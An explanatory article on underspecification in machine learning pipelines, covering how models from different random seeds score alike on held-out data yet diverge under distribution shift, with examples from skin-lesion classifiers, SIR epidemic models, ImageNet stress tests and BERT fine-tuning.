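# Underspecification in Machine Learning Pipelines

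## What is an underspecified pipeline?

A machine learning pipeline, the procedure used to build a model, is underspecified when its data and checks leave open which of many different models it will produce, although all of them pass the checks equally well. Similarly, the equations x + y + z = 10 and x − y = 2 don't determine the values of their three unknowns. The values (3, 1, 6) satisfy both equations, and so do (5, 3, 2) and infinitely many others. These two solutions give different values for z, 6 and 2, and only a third equation could decide between them.

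### From data to a delivered model

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Suppose a hospital wants software that tells melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Engineers collect photographs with known diagnoses and randomly split them into a larger training set and a smaller held-out set. An algorithm adjusts a model's weights (internal numbers, of which a neural network can have many millions) until the model's outputs mostly match the diagnoses in the training set. The engineers then test the model on the held-out set, which was not used in training. The share of these photographs that the model classifies correctly is its held-out accuracy. Researchers also call this in-distribution accuracy, because the random split means that both sets come from the same cameras and the same kinds of patients.

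*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. This includes data preparation, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), settings such as the number of passes through the data, and the final check on the held-out set. It also includes the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The seed determines the network's starting weights, which are usually random, and the order of the training examples, but the choice of seed is arbitrary and reflects no belief about the task the model is learning.

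The choice can still matter. Breiman (2001) recalled in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that he once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

When a model is deployed at a second hospital with a different camera, or more patients with dark skin, the photographs differ systematically from those in the training set. This is a distribution shift, and high held-out accuracy does not guarantee that the model will perform well under it. How the model classifies the new photographs depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training procedure or a model favour one way of generalising over another that fits the data equally well. If large lesions in the training photographs nearly always have ragged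 outlines and small ones rarely do, a model can classify by size or by outline and score the same. At a clinic that sees small, ragged melanomas, a model that classifies by size will miss them.

### The near-optimal set

In symbols, a pipeline picks a predictor f out of a model class F, the collection of all functions that the chosen architecture can represent. Let P stand for the training distribution, the common source of the training and held-out examples, and let ℓ be a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. The risk of f is its average loss over P:

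R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) that come from P.

Training approximately minimizes the risk on the training set. The held-out set then gives an estimate of the risk that training has not biased downward. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the near-optimal set, which contains the predictors in F that the pipeline could return and whose risk is practically as low as any other's. A pipeline is underspecified when F* has many distinct members.

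Many neural network pipelines probably meet that definition. This is harmless in itself, since two members of F* may differ only on inputs they will never receive. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the wider field, distinguishes the existence of many good models from the variation in their behaviour that matters in context, and reserves the word "multiplicity" for the variation. D'Amour and colleagues describe variation that matters in this sense. Members of F* can embody different inductive biases and perform equally well on average over P, but behave differently on data from other distributions.

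The definition also needs a margin within which two risks count as equal. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes one way to set it. The method starts with a reference model that performs satisfactorily and a tolerance ε, then collects every model in the class whose test error is within ε of the reference model's. This collection, called the Rashomon set, is similar to F*, but it includes every function in the class that performs well enough, even one that training would hardly ever find. There is no general rule for choosing ε, which depends on the application. On 10,000 held-out photographs, an ε of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of ten errors, which may or may not matter to a hospital.

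Two equally accurate models can also disagree on many individual inputs. Their disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. If each model is right on 90 per cent of inputs, the rate can be anything from zero, when they make identical mistakes, to 20 per cent, when they never make a mistake on the same input.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a textbook model of an epidemic. The model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and has two unknown parameters: the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, almost everybody is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks therefore determine little beyond this difference. For example, a β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days and a β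 of 0.35 per day with a D of 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day.

Early on, the two curves are practically the same, so testing on held-out days from the same weeks will not distinguish them. Later they diverge widely, and under the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 23 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated the fitting, the forecast depended on the algorithm's starting parameter values. More case counts from the first weeks would not help much, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would supply the missing equation.

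### When the best predictor is the wrong one

A pipeline can work exactly as designed and still produce a model that fails in deployment, because the best predictor on the training distribution is sometimes wrong for the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural failure, which they illustrate with surgical ink, from underspecification, where the failure comes from a choice that the data left open.

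Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with a violet skin marker. Ink and melanoma therefore occur together in collections of these photographs, and a model that treats ink as a sign of cancer lowers its risk on P. This also raises its held-out accuracy, since the held-out photographs contain the same ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured the effect in a network approved as a medical device for the European market. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without violet ink. The network correctly cleared 84.1 per cent of the moles without ink but only 45.8 per cent with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised the figure to 97.2 per cent. They suggest that the network may have learned the association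 because ink was predominant among the melanoma pictures in its training data.

Engineers can in principle tell the two kinds of failure apart by training the same pipeline several times and changing only the seed. A structural defect should appear in every copy, because every copy lowers its risk by using the same misleading cue. With underspecification, the copies score alike on held-out data, but some do well on the new data and others do badly. If Q is the deployment distribution, a structural failure means that R_Q is high for every member of F*, while underspecification means that R_Q varies widely within F*. The experiments of D'Amour and colleagues rely on this contrast.

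Real cases are harder to classify. Winkler and colleagues tested a single network, so their results don't establish whether ink would have affected a retrained copy as much. The cropped pictures also give some reason to doubt the label "structural". The network separated moles from melanomas very well with no ink in view, so a model that ignored ink might have scored nearly as well on the training distribution. If so, F* would contain both models that rely on ink and models that ignore it, and the ink problem would be one of underspecification. The answer depends on how much using the ink improves accuracy on P and how wide a margin one allows.

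A pipeline can have both faults. All its models may lose accuracy on blurred photographs, some much more than others. Agreement between models trained from different seeds is weaker evidence than divergence, because the training procedure may favour one kind of solution so strongly that every seed leads to the same failure. In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues (2022) trained sets of models under a constraint that forced each to rely on different features of the data. Standard training misses most of the useful features they found this way.

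Structural failures and underspecification need different repairs. In a structural failure, F* contains no good model, so someone has to change the data or the training objective. With underspecification, F* may already contain a good model. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. Even a pipeline that could return a model meeting all the requirements guarantees only accurate prediction on held-out data.

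### Stress tests

Engineers need a measurement other than R_P to tell the members of F* apart. A stress test is an evaluation designed to check one required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified test divides test data into subgroups and scores each one separately. One study did this with models that recognise skin conditions in photographs, grouping patients by estimated skin type. A small subgroup has little effect on the overall average, so accuracy for one skin type can vary widely between models whose overall accuracy is about the same. The test needs no new photographs, only a record of each patient's group. That record can be unreliable. In this study, trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from the photographs.

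A shifted test evaluates a model on the same task but with data that differs from its training data. One such test, for models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, used images from a type of camera that was absent from the training set. Researchers who have no second source of data can create shifted data by blurring or pixelating the images they already have.

A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect. For example, one of the language models in the study rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The tester has it compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking", and then with "a woman is walking". If the model does not link the profession to a gender, the two ratings should be equal. The tester does not need to know the correct rating for either pair, so such tests are easy to write in bulk. However, a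 model could pass by rating everything the same, so a contrastive test is useful only alongside some measure of accuracy.

### What was new in 2020

Much of this was already known. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different parameter values imply the same distribution of data, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. Breiman called the abundance of equally accurate models the "Rashomon effect", after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories. He noted that there are roughly 140,000 ways to pick five explanatory variables out of 30, and that many of the resulting models will generally fit within one per cent of the best but imply that different variables matter. Later work on "predictive multiplicity" shifted the focus from explanations to decisions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the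 case of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would approve.

In a November 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues added the link to deployment. They claimed that underspecification is a key obstacle to training models that behave as expected in use, and that it is common in modern pipelines, with practical consequences. Their evidence came from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, risk prediction from hospital records, and genomics. D'Amour and Heller report that changing the seed produced substantial variation in every domain where the team ran the experiment. However, the team chose those domains, so the results can't be used to estimate how often underspecification occurs across machine learning.

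Some later papers use a narrower, statistical version of the idea. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, treats underspecification as extra variance that seeds add to a model's score, and examines how much larger one model's lead must then be to support a claim that it is better than another. Seeds are convenient to vary, but D'Amour and Heller also list data order and hardware among the arbitrary choices that can determine which member of F* a pipeline returns.

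## Why can held-out data not separate the candidates?

A held-out test estimates one number, a model's average performance on data from the training distribution P. If a model classifies 95 per cent of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Its accuracy on further photographs from the same source therefore very probably lies between 94.6 and 95.4 per cent, provided nobody used the held-out set to tune the model. D'Amour and colleagues describe this guarantee as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from P. The guarantee does not cover accuracy on any particular kind of photograph, or on data from other sources.

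### A rare kind of input

Consider again the two models that classify skin lesions, one by size and the other by outline. Suppose that small, ragged melanomas make up 0.1 per cent of the hospital's photographs, and that the outline model gets all of them right and the size model gets all of them wrong. On everything else the two models give the same answers, 95 per cent of them correct. At this hospital the outline model's accuracy is 95.0 per cent and the size model's is 94.9 per cent. At a second clinic, where these melanomas make up 20 per cent of the photographs, they score 96 and 76 per cent.

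The general formula is short. Let p_k be the share of inputs of kind k in P, q_k their share in the deployment distribution Q, and r_k(f) the error rate of model f on that kind. If inputs of each kind look the same in both places, then

R_P(f) = Σ p_k r_k(f) and R_Q(f) = Σ q_k r_k(f).

When two models differ on only one kind of input, moving from P to Q multiplies the gap between them by q_k / p_k. Here that factor is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, so a gap of 0.1 points becomes 20 points.

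A test set of 10,000 photographs would contain about ten of these melanomas, so the gap comes to about ten errors, less than half the standard error of either score. Testing both models on the same photographs removes some of the noise, and would be enough to reveal the gap if the models agreed on every other photograph. But networks trained from different seeds usually disagree on many others. Suppose there are another 400 photographs on which exactly one of the two models is right, and chance decides which. The difference between their error counts then has a standard deviation of 20, so the ten melanomas shift it by only half a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from chance. Even an engineer who noticed the lead of 0.1 point would have no reason to think it mattered more than any other lead of that size.

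This can happen even if the correct diagnosis for a given input is the same at both sites. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. If that relation also changed, even a model that made no errors on P could fail.

### What theory guarantees under a shift

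The theory of domain adaptation deals with models that learn from one distribution and then face another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the typical form of its guarantees, which in the notation used here is

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q).

The left side is the change in the model's accuracy between the two distributions, and d is a distance between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If the hospital and the clinic differ only in how common small, ragged melanomas are, the total variation distance is 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199. A model with 95 per cent accuracy at the hospital can then have an accuracy anywhere from 75.1 to 100 per cent at the clinic. The outline model gains one percentage point and the size model loses 19, so both stay within the bound.

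The bound can't be used to tell the two models apart, because d(P, Q) depends only on the distributions, so models with the same held-out accuracy all get the same range. It also doesn't determine where in that range each model will fall. Every model might lose exactly five points, or some might lose nothing and others 19. Miller and colleagues note that such bounds limit how far accuracy on Q can differ from accuracy on P but do not imply any trend.

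For photographs, the range is often too wide to be useful. If a detail such as sensor noise reliably reveals which camera took a picture, P and Q have no images in common. Their total variation distance is then 1, and the bound allows any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, even if every model ignores sensor noise. Theorists have therefore developed distances that count only differences that can affect the predictions of the class of models in use.

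Bounds of this type usually have three terms, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out. The risk on Q is at most the sum of the risk on P, a divergence between the two input distributions, and the combined error of the single model that does best on both distributions together. If the last term is large, no model in the class does well on both, and the failure is structural. If it is small, some model does well on both, but the bound does not show whether the pipeline has returned that model or another with the same held-out score.

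### Two epidemics with one growth rate

The epidemic model shows the same ambiguity with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the infectious period D. If S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people in a population of N, its equations are

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D.

In the first weeks S/N is close to 1, and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I. Its solution depends on β and D only through the growth rate:

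I(t) ≈ I(0) e^((β − 1/D)t).

A disease with β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days grows at a rate of 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.6 per day and D = 2 days, because 0.6 − 1/2 is also 0.1. In both cases, the number of infected people doubles about every seven days. If ten people in a city of a million are infected at the start, about 200 are infected a month later under either set of values, and the two curves differ by roughly one person.

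How large the epidemic becomes depends on a different combination, the basic reproduction number R₀ = βD. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects while nearly everybody is still susceptible. It is 2.0 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀, because each infected person then infects just one other on average. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the infected share at that moment, for an epidemic that begins with almost everybody susceptible:

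I_peak / N = 1 − 1/R₀ − ln(R₀)/R₀.

For the first disease this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.347, or about 15 per cent of the population. For the second it is 1 − 0.833 − 0.152, or about 1.5 per cent. By the end, about 80 per cent of people have caught the first disease and about 31 per cent the second.

Epidemiologists had encountered this problem in real outbreaks. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) gives an example in which cases grow at a rate of 1/28 a day, and reproduction numbers (R₀) of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 all fit the early data equally well. In this example R₀ = 1 + rD, where r is the growth rate and D is the infectious period, so the three values correspond to infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days.

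Early counts contain slightly more information than the growth rate, because the susceptible share starts to fall with the first infection. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that counts without any noise would determine both parameters, but noise leaves them poorly determined. They simulated an epidemic with a true reproduction number of 3, added random noise to the daily counts 1,000 times, and fitted the model to each version. The estimates lay close to a line along which β − 1/D is constant, and the estimated reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the fits used data well beyond the first few weeks, up to the point where more than half the population had been infected. They chose the noise level for illustration, so the width of that range is not necessarily typical.

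### A shift aimed at one model

Neural networks are much harder to analyse than a model with two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues therefore study a simplified network, the random-feature model, for which they can calculate the risk exactly when the network is very large. The input x is a list of d numbers. The network computes N features from it using random weights W, which training never changes, and then combines the features using weights θ, which training does adjust:

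f_W(x) = θ · σ(Wx).

Here σ is a non-linear function that acts on each feature separately. The target is linear in the input, y = b · x, for some fixed vector b. The random weights W represent the seed. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm, or length.

The first result is that, as the numbers of inputs, features and training examples grow in fixed proportion, the held-out risk on P approaches a value that does not depend on the random weights W. Two models with independent weights W₁ and W₂ therefore get practically the same score, however large the held-out set.

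They reach that score by making different errors. Write h₁ and h₂ for the two models' errors, meaning prediction minus correct answer, and R for the risk they share, here the average squared error. The average squared difference between their predictions is then

E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] − 2E[h₁h₂] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂].

The mean squared difference between the two models' predictions would be zero if they made identical errors. D'Amour and colleagues find that it is not far from 2R over a wide range of network sizes, so E[h₁h₂] is close to zero. They describe the two prediction functions as nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Strictly, their derivation shows this for the errors, since the predictions themselves both approximate the same correct answer.

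The last step is to find a distribution on which the difference matters. D'Amour and colleagues add the same small vector x₀ to every test input, chosen to target a particular model f_W₀. Because that model is imperfect, its output also responds to movement in some directions perpendicular to b, where the correct answer doesn't change. They point x₀ in the direction of this stray response, so the model's predictions all shift while the correct answers stay the same. A model with independently drawn weights has a stray response that points mostly in other directions, so the same shift has little effect on it. In their calculations with 80-dimensional inputs, the shift roughly tripled the targeted model's risk and barely changed the other model's.

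One objection is that no hospital chooses its camera to harm the model from one particular random seed. In 80 dimensions, a shift of the same length in a random direction would have, on average, an eightieth of its squared length along the direction that harms the targeted model. Miller and colleagues prove, in a simple theoretical setting, that accuracy on Q closely follows accuracy on P if the direction of the shift is independent of the models. They observe that this relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction.

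The analysis proves that candidates with equal held-out risk can have very different weaknesses, and that a small shift is enough to expose one of them. It doesn't estimate how often an ordinary change of camera, hospital or population will do so. D'Amour and colleagues argue that similar dynamics occur in many modern pipelines, but only experiments with trained networks and realistic shifts can support that claim.

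### When more data help

Enlarging the held-out set does not remove the problem. Let R̂_P(f) be the risk that engineers measure on the held-out set. The risk in deployment is then

R_Q(f) = R̂_P(f) + [R_P(f) − R̂_P(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

A larger sample from P shrinks the first bracket, which is sampling error. It does not change the second bracket, the effect of the shift, however precisely the engineers know R_P. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that classical theory controls only the gap between measured and true risk under P, and that any statement about Q needs further assumptions.

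Cross-validation has the same limitation. Engineers typically divide their data into five parts, train five models, each with a different part held out for testing, and average the five scores. The average usually varies less than a single score, but all five parts come from P. If the photographs include hardly any small, ragged melanomas, each part will have hardly any too.

Other routine checks can also miss the difference. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) compares two models trained on different subsets of the features. They performed similarly on held-out data and deteriorated in similar ways when the inputs became noisier. On data from a later period, both still predicted about as well as before, but they assigned systematically different values to the quantity they were supposed to measure.

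More training data from P can still help. In the random-feature model, the predictions of two networks with different random weights converge when training examples greatly outnumber features. More data can also raise accuracy under a shift without changing how that accuracy relates to the held-out score. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using between 1 and 80 per cent of it, and tested them on the original collection and a newer one made in a similar way. Models trained on more data scored higher on both, and the pairs of scores stayed on the same line.

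Whether extra data can separate the size model from the outline model depends on what P contains. If small, ragged melanomas are rare but present, a large enough sample will include enough of them to separate the models. A held-out set of 190,000 photographs would contain about 190 and would reduce the standard error to 0.05 points. Collecting 200 photographs of such melanomas directly would take much less work, but somebody would first have to suspect that they matter. If the hospital never sees such a melanoma, no number of its photographs will help. D'Amour and colleagues describe failures from underspecification as a lack of positivity, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of circumstances have some chance of appearing in the data.

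As an epidemic progresses, later data eventually provide the variation that early data lack. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated an outbreak and calculated how much a forecaster could expect to learn from each further day of observations. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as it had been before any data came in. The transmission rate remained the hardest quantity to estimate. The speed of decline after the peak gradually revealed the recovery rate, which ruled out some of the parameter combinations that had fitted the early growth, but by then it was too late for a forecast of the peak to be useful.

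## How is underspecification detected, and what was found in image classifiers?

A single trained model gives no sign of what else its pipeline might have returned, so D'Amour and colleagues compare many models from the same pipeline. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Train a set of models that differ only in the random seed, or in some other choice that engineers regard as unimportant.
2. Confirm that the models perform practically equally well on held-out data.
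3. Run every model on one or more stress tests.
4. Examine how the stress-test scores vary from model to model.

The last step involves three checks. The stress-test scores should vary widely, usually relative to the variation in held-out scores. The held-out scores should not predict the stress-test scores, since otherwise an engineer could just pick the model with the best held-out score. Finally, the variation should be systematic, meaning that some models are better at the shifted task rather than luckier with the test images.

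When the held-out set is small, failing to find a difference between models doesn't show that they are equally good. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four architectures on each of five sets of medical images. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. For each group of 50, the team calculated how far a model had to fall behind the best one before the difference in their error rates was statistically detectable. Only two of the 1,000 models fell that far behind, yet the accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies on breast ultrasounds differed by up to 16 per cent.

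The protocol gives a lower bound on underspecification. Changing the seed explores only the near-optimal models that one training procedure tends to reach, and a different optimiser or way of preparing the data might produce models that no seed would. The stress tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to check. Even where the scores hardly vary, the behaviour may still depend on a choice that the experiment held fixed. The lower bound applies to how much the models can differ, not to how much harm the differences do, because a stress test harsher than the conditions of actual use can make the differences look more important than they are.

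### Fifty ResNets and thirty BiT models

The image experiments date from 2020 and used models current at the time. The models all classified photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and a standard held-out set of 50,000 images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, changing only the seed. The copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

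They also produced 30 versions of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger Google model. All 30 started from the same network, which Google had already trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. The team then trained this network further on ImageNet, a stage called fine-tuning, and varied only this stage. They changed the seed and the method of setting the initial weights for fine-tuning, with ten runs for each of three methods. The BiT models' accuracy averaged 86.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

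One of the two stress tests, ImageNet-C, consists of digitally degraded copies of the ordinary held-out photographs, for instance with pixelation or reduced contrast. D'Amour and colleagues reported results for the strongest level of each type of degradation. The other test, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of everyday objects against varied backgrounds, at unusual angles and from different viewpoints. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

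| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, standard deviation (points) | BiT, mean accuracy (%) | BiT, standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

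The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 scores was about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on the originals. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on the originals. An engineer who trained only one of these models would not have known whether it was among the best or the worst.

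Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If all the models were equally good and differed only by luck in which images they recognised, the standard deviation on 50,000 images could be at most √(0.25 / 50,000), or 0.22 points. The figure for pixelation is about eleven times that. For brightness, the ResNet-50 figure only just exceeds the limit and the BiT figure doesn't. D'Amour and Heller later wrote that performance on some corruptions varied by "orders of magnitude" more than on the standard test, but the largest ratio in the results above is just over 20, which is closer to a single order of magnitude.

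Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of how well models handled the corruptions. For every corruption in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation with ImageNet accuracy included zero. Models that scored well on one corruption did not reliably score well on another. With only 50 and 30 models, these intervals rule out a very close relation but not a modest one. Differences of a tenth of a point would probably not predict much anyway, since they may be mostly sampling noise, as Jordan's later study of about 1,000 ImageNet runs suggests.

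### A milder result on ObjectNet

ObjectNet is arguably closer to what a deployed classifier would face, because its images are real photographs without artificial degradation. The models varied far less on ObjectNet than on the corrupted images. The standard deviation was about twice the ImageNet figure for ResNet-50 and about five times for BiT, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledged that this contrast was less striking.

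Held-out ImageNet accuracy also gave some guidance about ObjectNet accuracy, at least for the BiT models. Their rank correlation between the two was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.71. For ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.22, and the interval included zero. The BiT model with the best ImageNet score could therefore be expected to do better than the average BiT model on ObjectNet, though only by about half a point if the relation is linear.

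D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to find out whether the remaining variation was systematic. Suppose 30 of the 50 models recognise a photograph. If no model is better than another, any other 30 could just as easily have recognised it. The test therefore shuffles the right and wrong answers among the models, separately for each photograph, and calculates how much the models' total scores then vary. Repeating this many times shows how much variation to expect from luck alone.

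Only about two reshufflings in 1,000 varied as much as the real ResNet-50 scores on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), and the proportion was even lower for BiT. On the ordinary ImageNet photographs, the real scores varied about as much as the reshuffled ones. So some copies seem to be better at ObjectNet than others, although for ResNet-50 the advantage is a few tenths of a point.

Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT models, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. Part of the increase comes from the choice of categories, because the ResNet-50 models disagreed on about 25 per cent of ImageNet photographs in the 113 categories that the two datasets share.

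Much of the rest probably reflects the greater number of errors. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that the expected disagreement rate of separately trained networks approximately equals their error rate when their combined confidence matches how often they are right. The ResNet-50 models disagreed less than that, but their disagreement rate was about two thirds of their error rate on both ImageNet (16 against 24 per cent) and ObjectNet (51 against 74 per cent). The permutation test is therefore better evidence than the disagreement rates that the seed affects how well a model handles ObjectNet.

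### More recent image models

Full repeats of the protocol on vision models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest result on ImageNet-C is in an appendix table of *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a way to make networks more robust to corruption. The table lists eight runs of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with different seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 68.5 per cent on clean images and from 34.2 to 37.6 per cent on ImageNet-C. The standard deviations work out to about 0.14 and 1.0 points. The three runs that tied for the best clean accuracy included both the worst and the best of the eight on corrupted images.

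The paper calls this variance minimal, which is reasonable for its purpose because every run beat the ordinary network's 32.9 per cent. A difference of 3.4 points between runs with identical clean scores is more of a concern for someone who has to deliver one model. However, much of the spread comes from a single run, and the standard deviation on ImageNet-C halves without it. The method also has random steps of its own, such as reordering the network's channels, so its seeds may change more than an ordinary seed does.

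Other properties can vary much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which is whether a mathematical proof can show that no small change to an input alters the model's answer. Across ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent and a gap of 83 per cent between the highest and lowest values. The paper contrasts this with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent in ImageNet accuracy, but that figure comes from a different set of models, so the comparison doesn't meet the protocol's requirement that the same models score equally on held-out data.

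### Does larger pretraining narrow the spread?

BiT, which was pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, was less sensitive to the seed than ResNet-50 on some tests but not others. The standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds was lower on pixelation (0.8 points, against 2.4 for ResNet-50) but higher on contrast (1.9 against 0.8) and ObjectNet (0.5 against 0.2). The difference on contrast is partly an effect of scale, because ResNet-50 recognised only 9 per cent of those images, which left little room for its scores to vary. As a share of mean accuracy, the standard deviation on contrast was about 4 per cent for BiT and 9 per cent for ResNet-50, while on ObjectNet it was close to 1 per cent for both. BiT also differs from ResNet-50 in size and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

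Held-out scores varied little between seeds when models were pretrained. Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with many seeds. The standard deviations were around 0.1 points, similar to what D'Amour and colleagues had found with and without pretraining. A small experiment in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) also included tests on shifted data. Over three seeds, a fine-tuned vision transformer had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet, 0.6 on ObjectNet and 0.7 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. The 500 categories used for fine-tuning also changed with each seed, so these figures don't measure the effect of ordinary training randomness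 alone.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that how much scores vary between random seeds depends heavily on the pretrained model. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with three seeds to identify infrastructure in satellite images. It measures macro F1, an average over categories of a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The standard deviation was 0.002 for a version of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, and 0.029 for CROMA, a model for satellite data. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar contrast between four pretrained models for chest X-rays, also over three seeds. The standard deviation of their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged from 0.001 or less to 0.014. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and neither comparison tests whether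 models with equal held-out scores behave differently when the data shifts.

A larger network does not necessarily behave more consistently. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two sizes of the EfficientNet architecture, with 5.3 and 19.5 million parameters. On scans of the retina, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and the share hardly changed.

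More pretraining may make fine-tuning less stable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) slightly disturbed the fine-tuning of vision transformers and measured the loss barrier between the resulting models, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. Barriers were about ten times as high for a transformer with an additional round of training on ImageNet as for one without it. A high barrier indicates that two runs ended in different regions of weight space, but the models might still perform equally well on a stress test.

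The BiT experiment was also limited because all 30 models shared one pretrained network. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining as well, using small transformers that learned from text statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 copies with different seeds, and the final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate angles between pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities from only the Americas or only the rest of the world, while the stress test mixed cities from both. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

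When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained copies with 14 seeds each, the results varied much less than between pretraining seeds, except for copies already near the borderline between success and failure. They tested no image models, but if image models behave the same way, the 30 BiT models may have shown only a small part of the variation that complete retraining would produce. Settling the question for a model like BiT would require repeating its pretraining on 300 million images several times, which few research groups could afford.

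## What changes in a language model when only the seed changes?

The image classifiers differed most on digitally degraded photographs, but language models can differ even more on short, grammatical sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Engineers first train BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of a particular task. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

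The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. Each of the 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 held-out pairs. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs. On 72 per cent of them, the 100 copies were either all right or all wrong.

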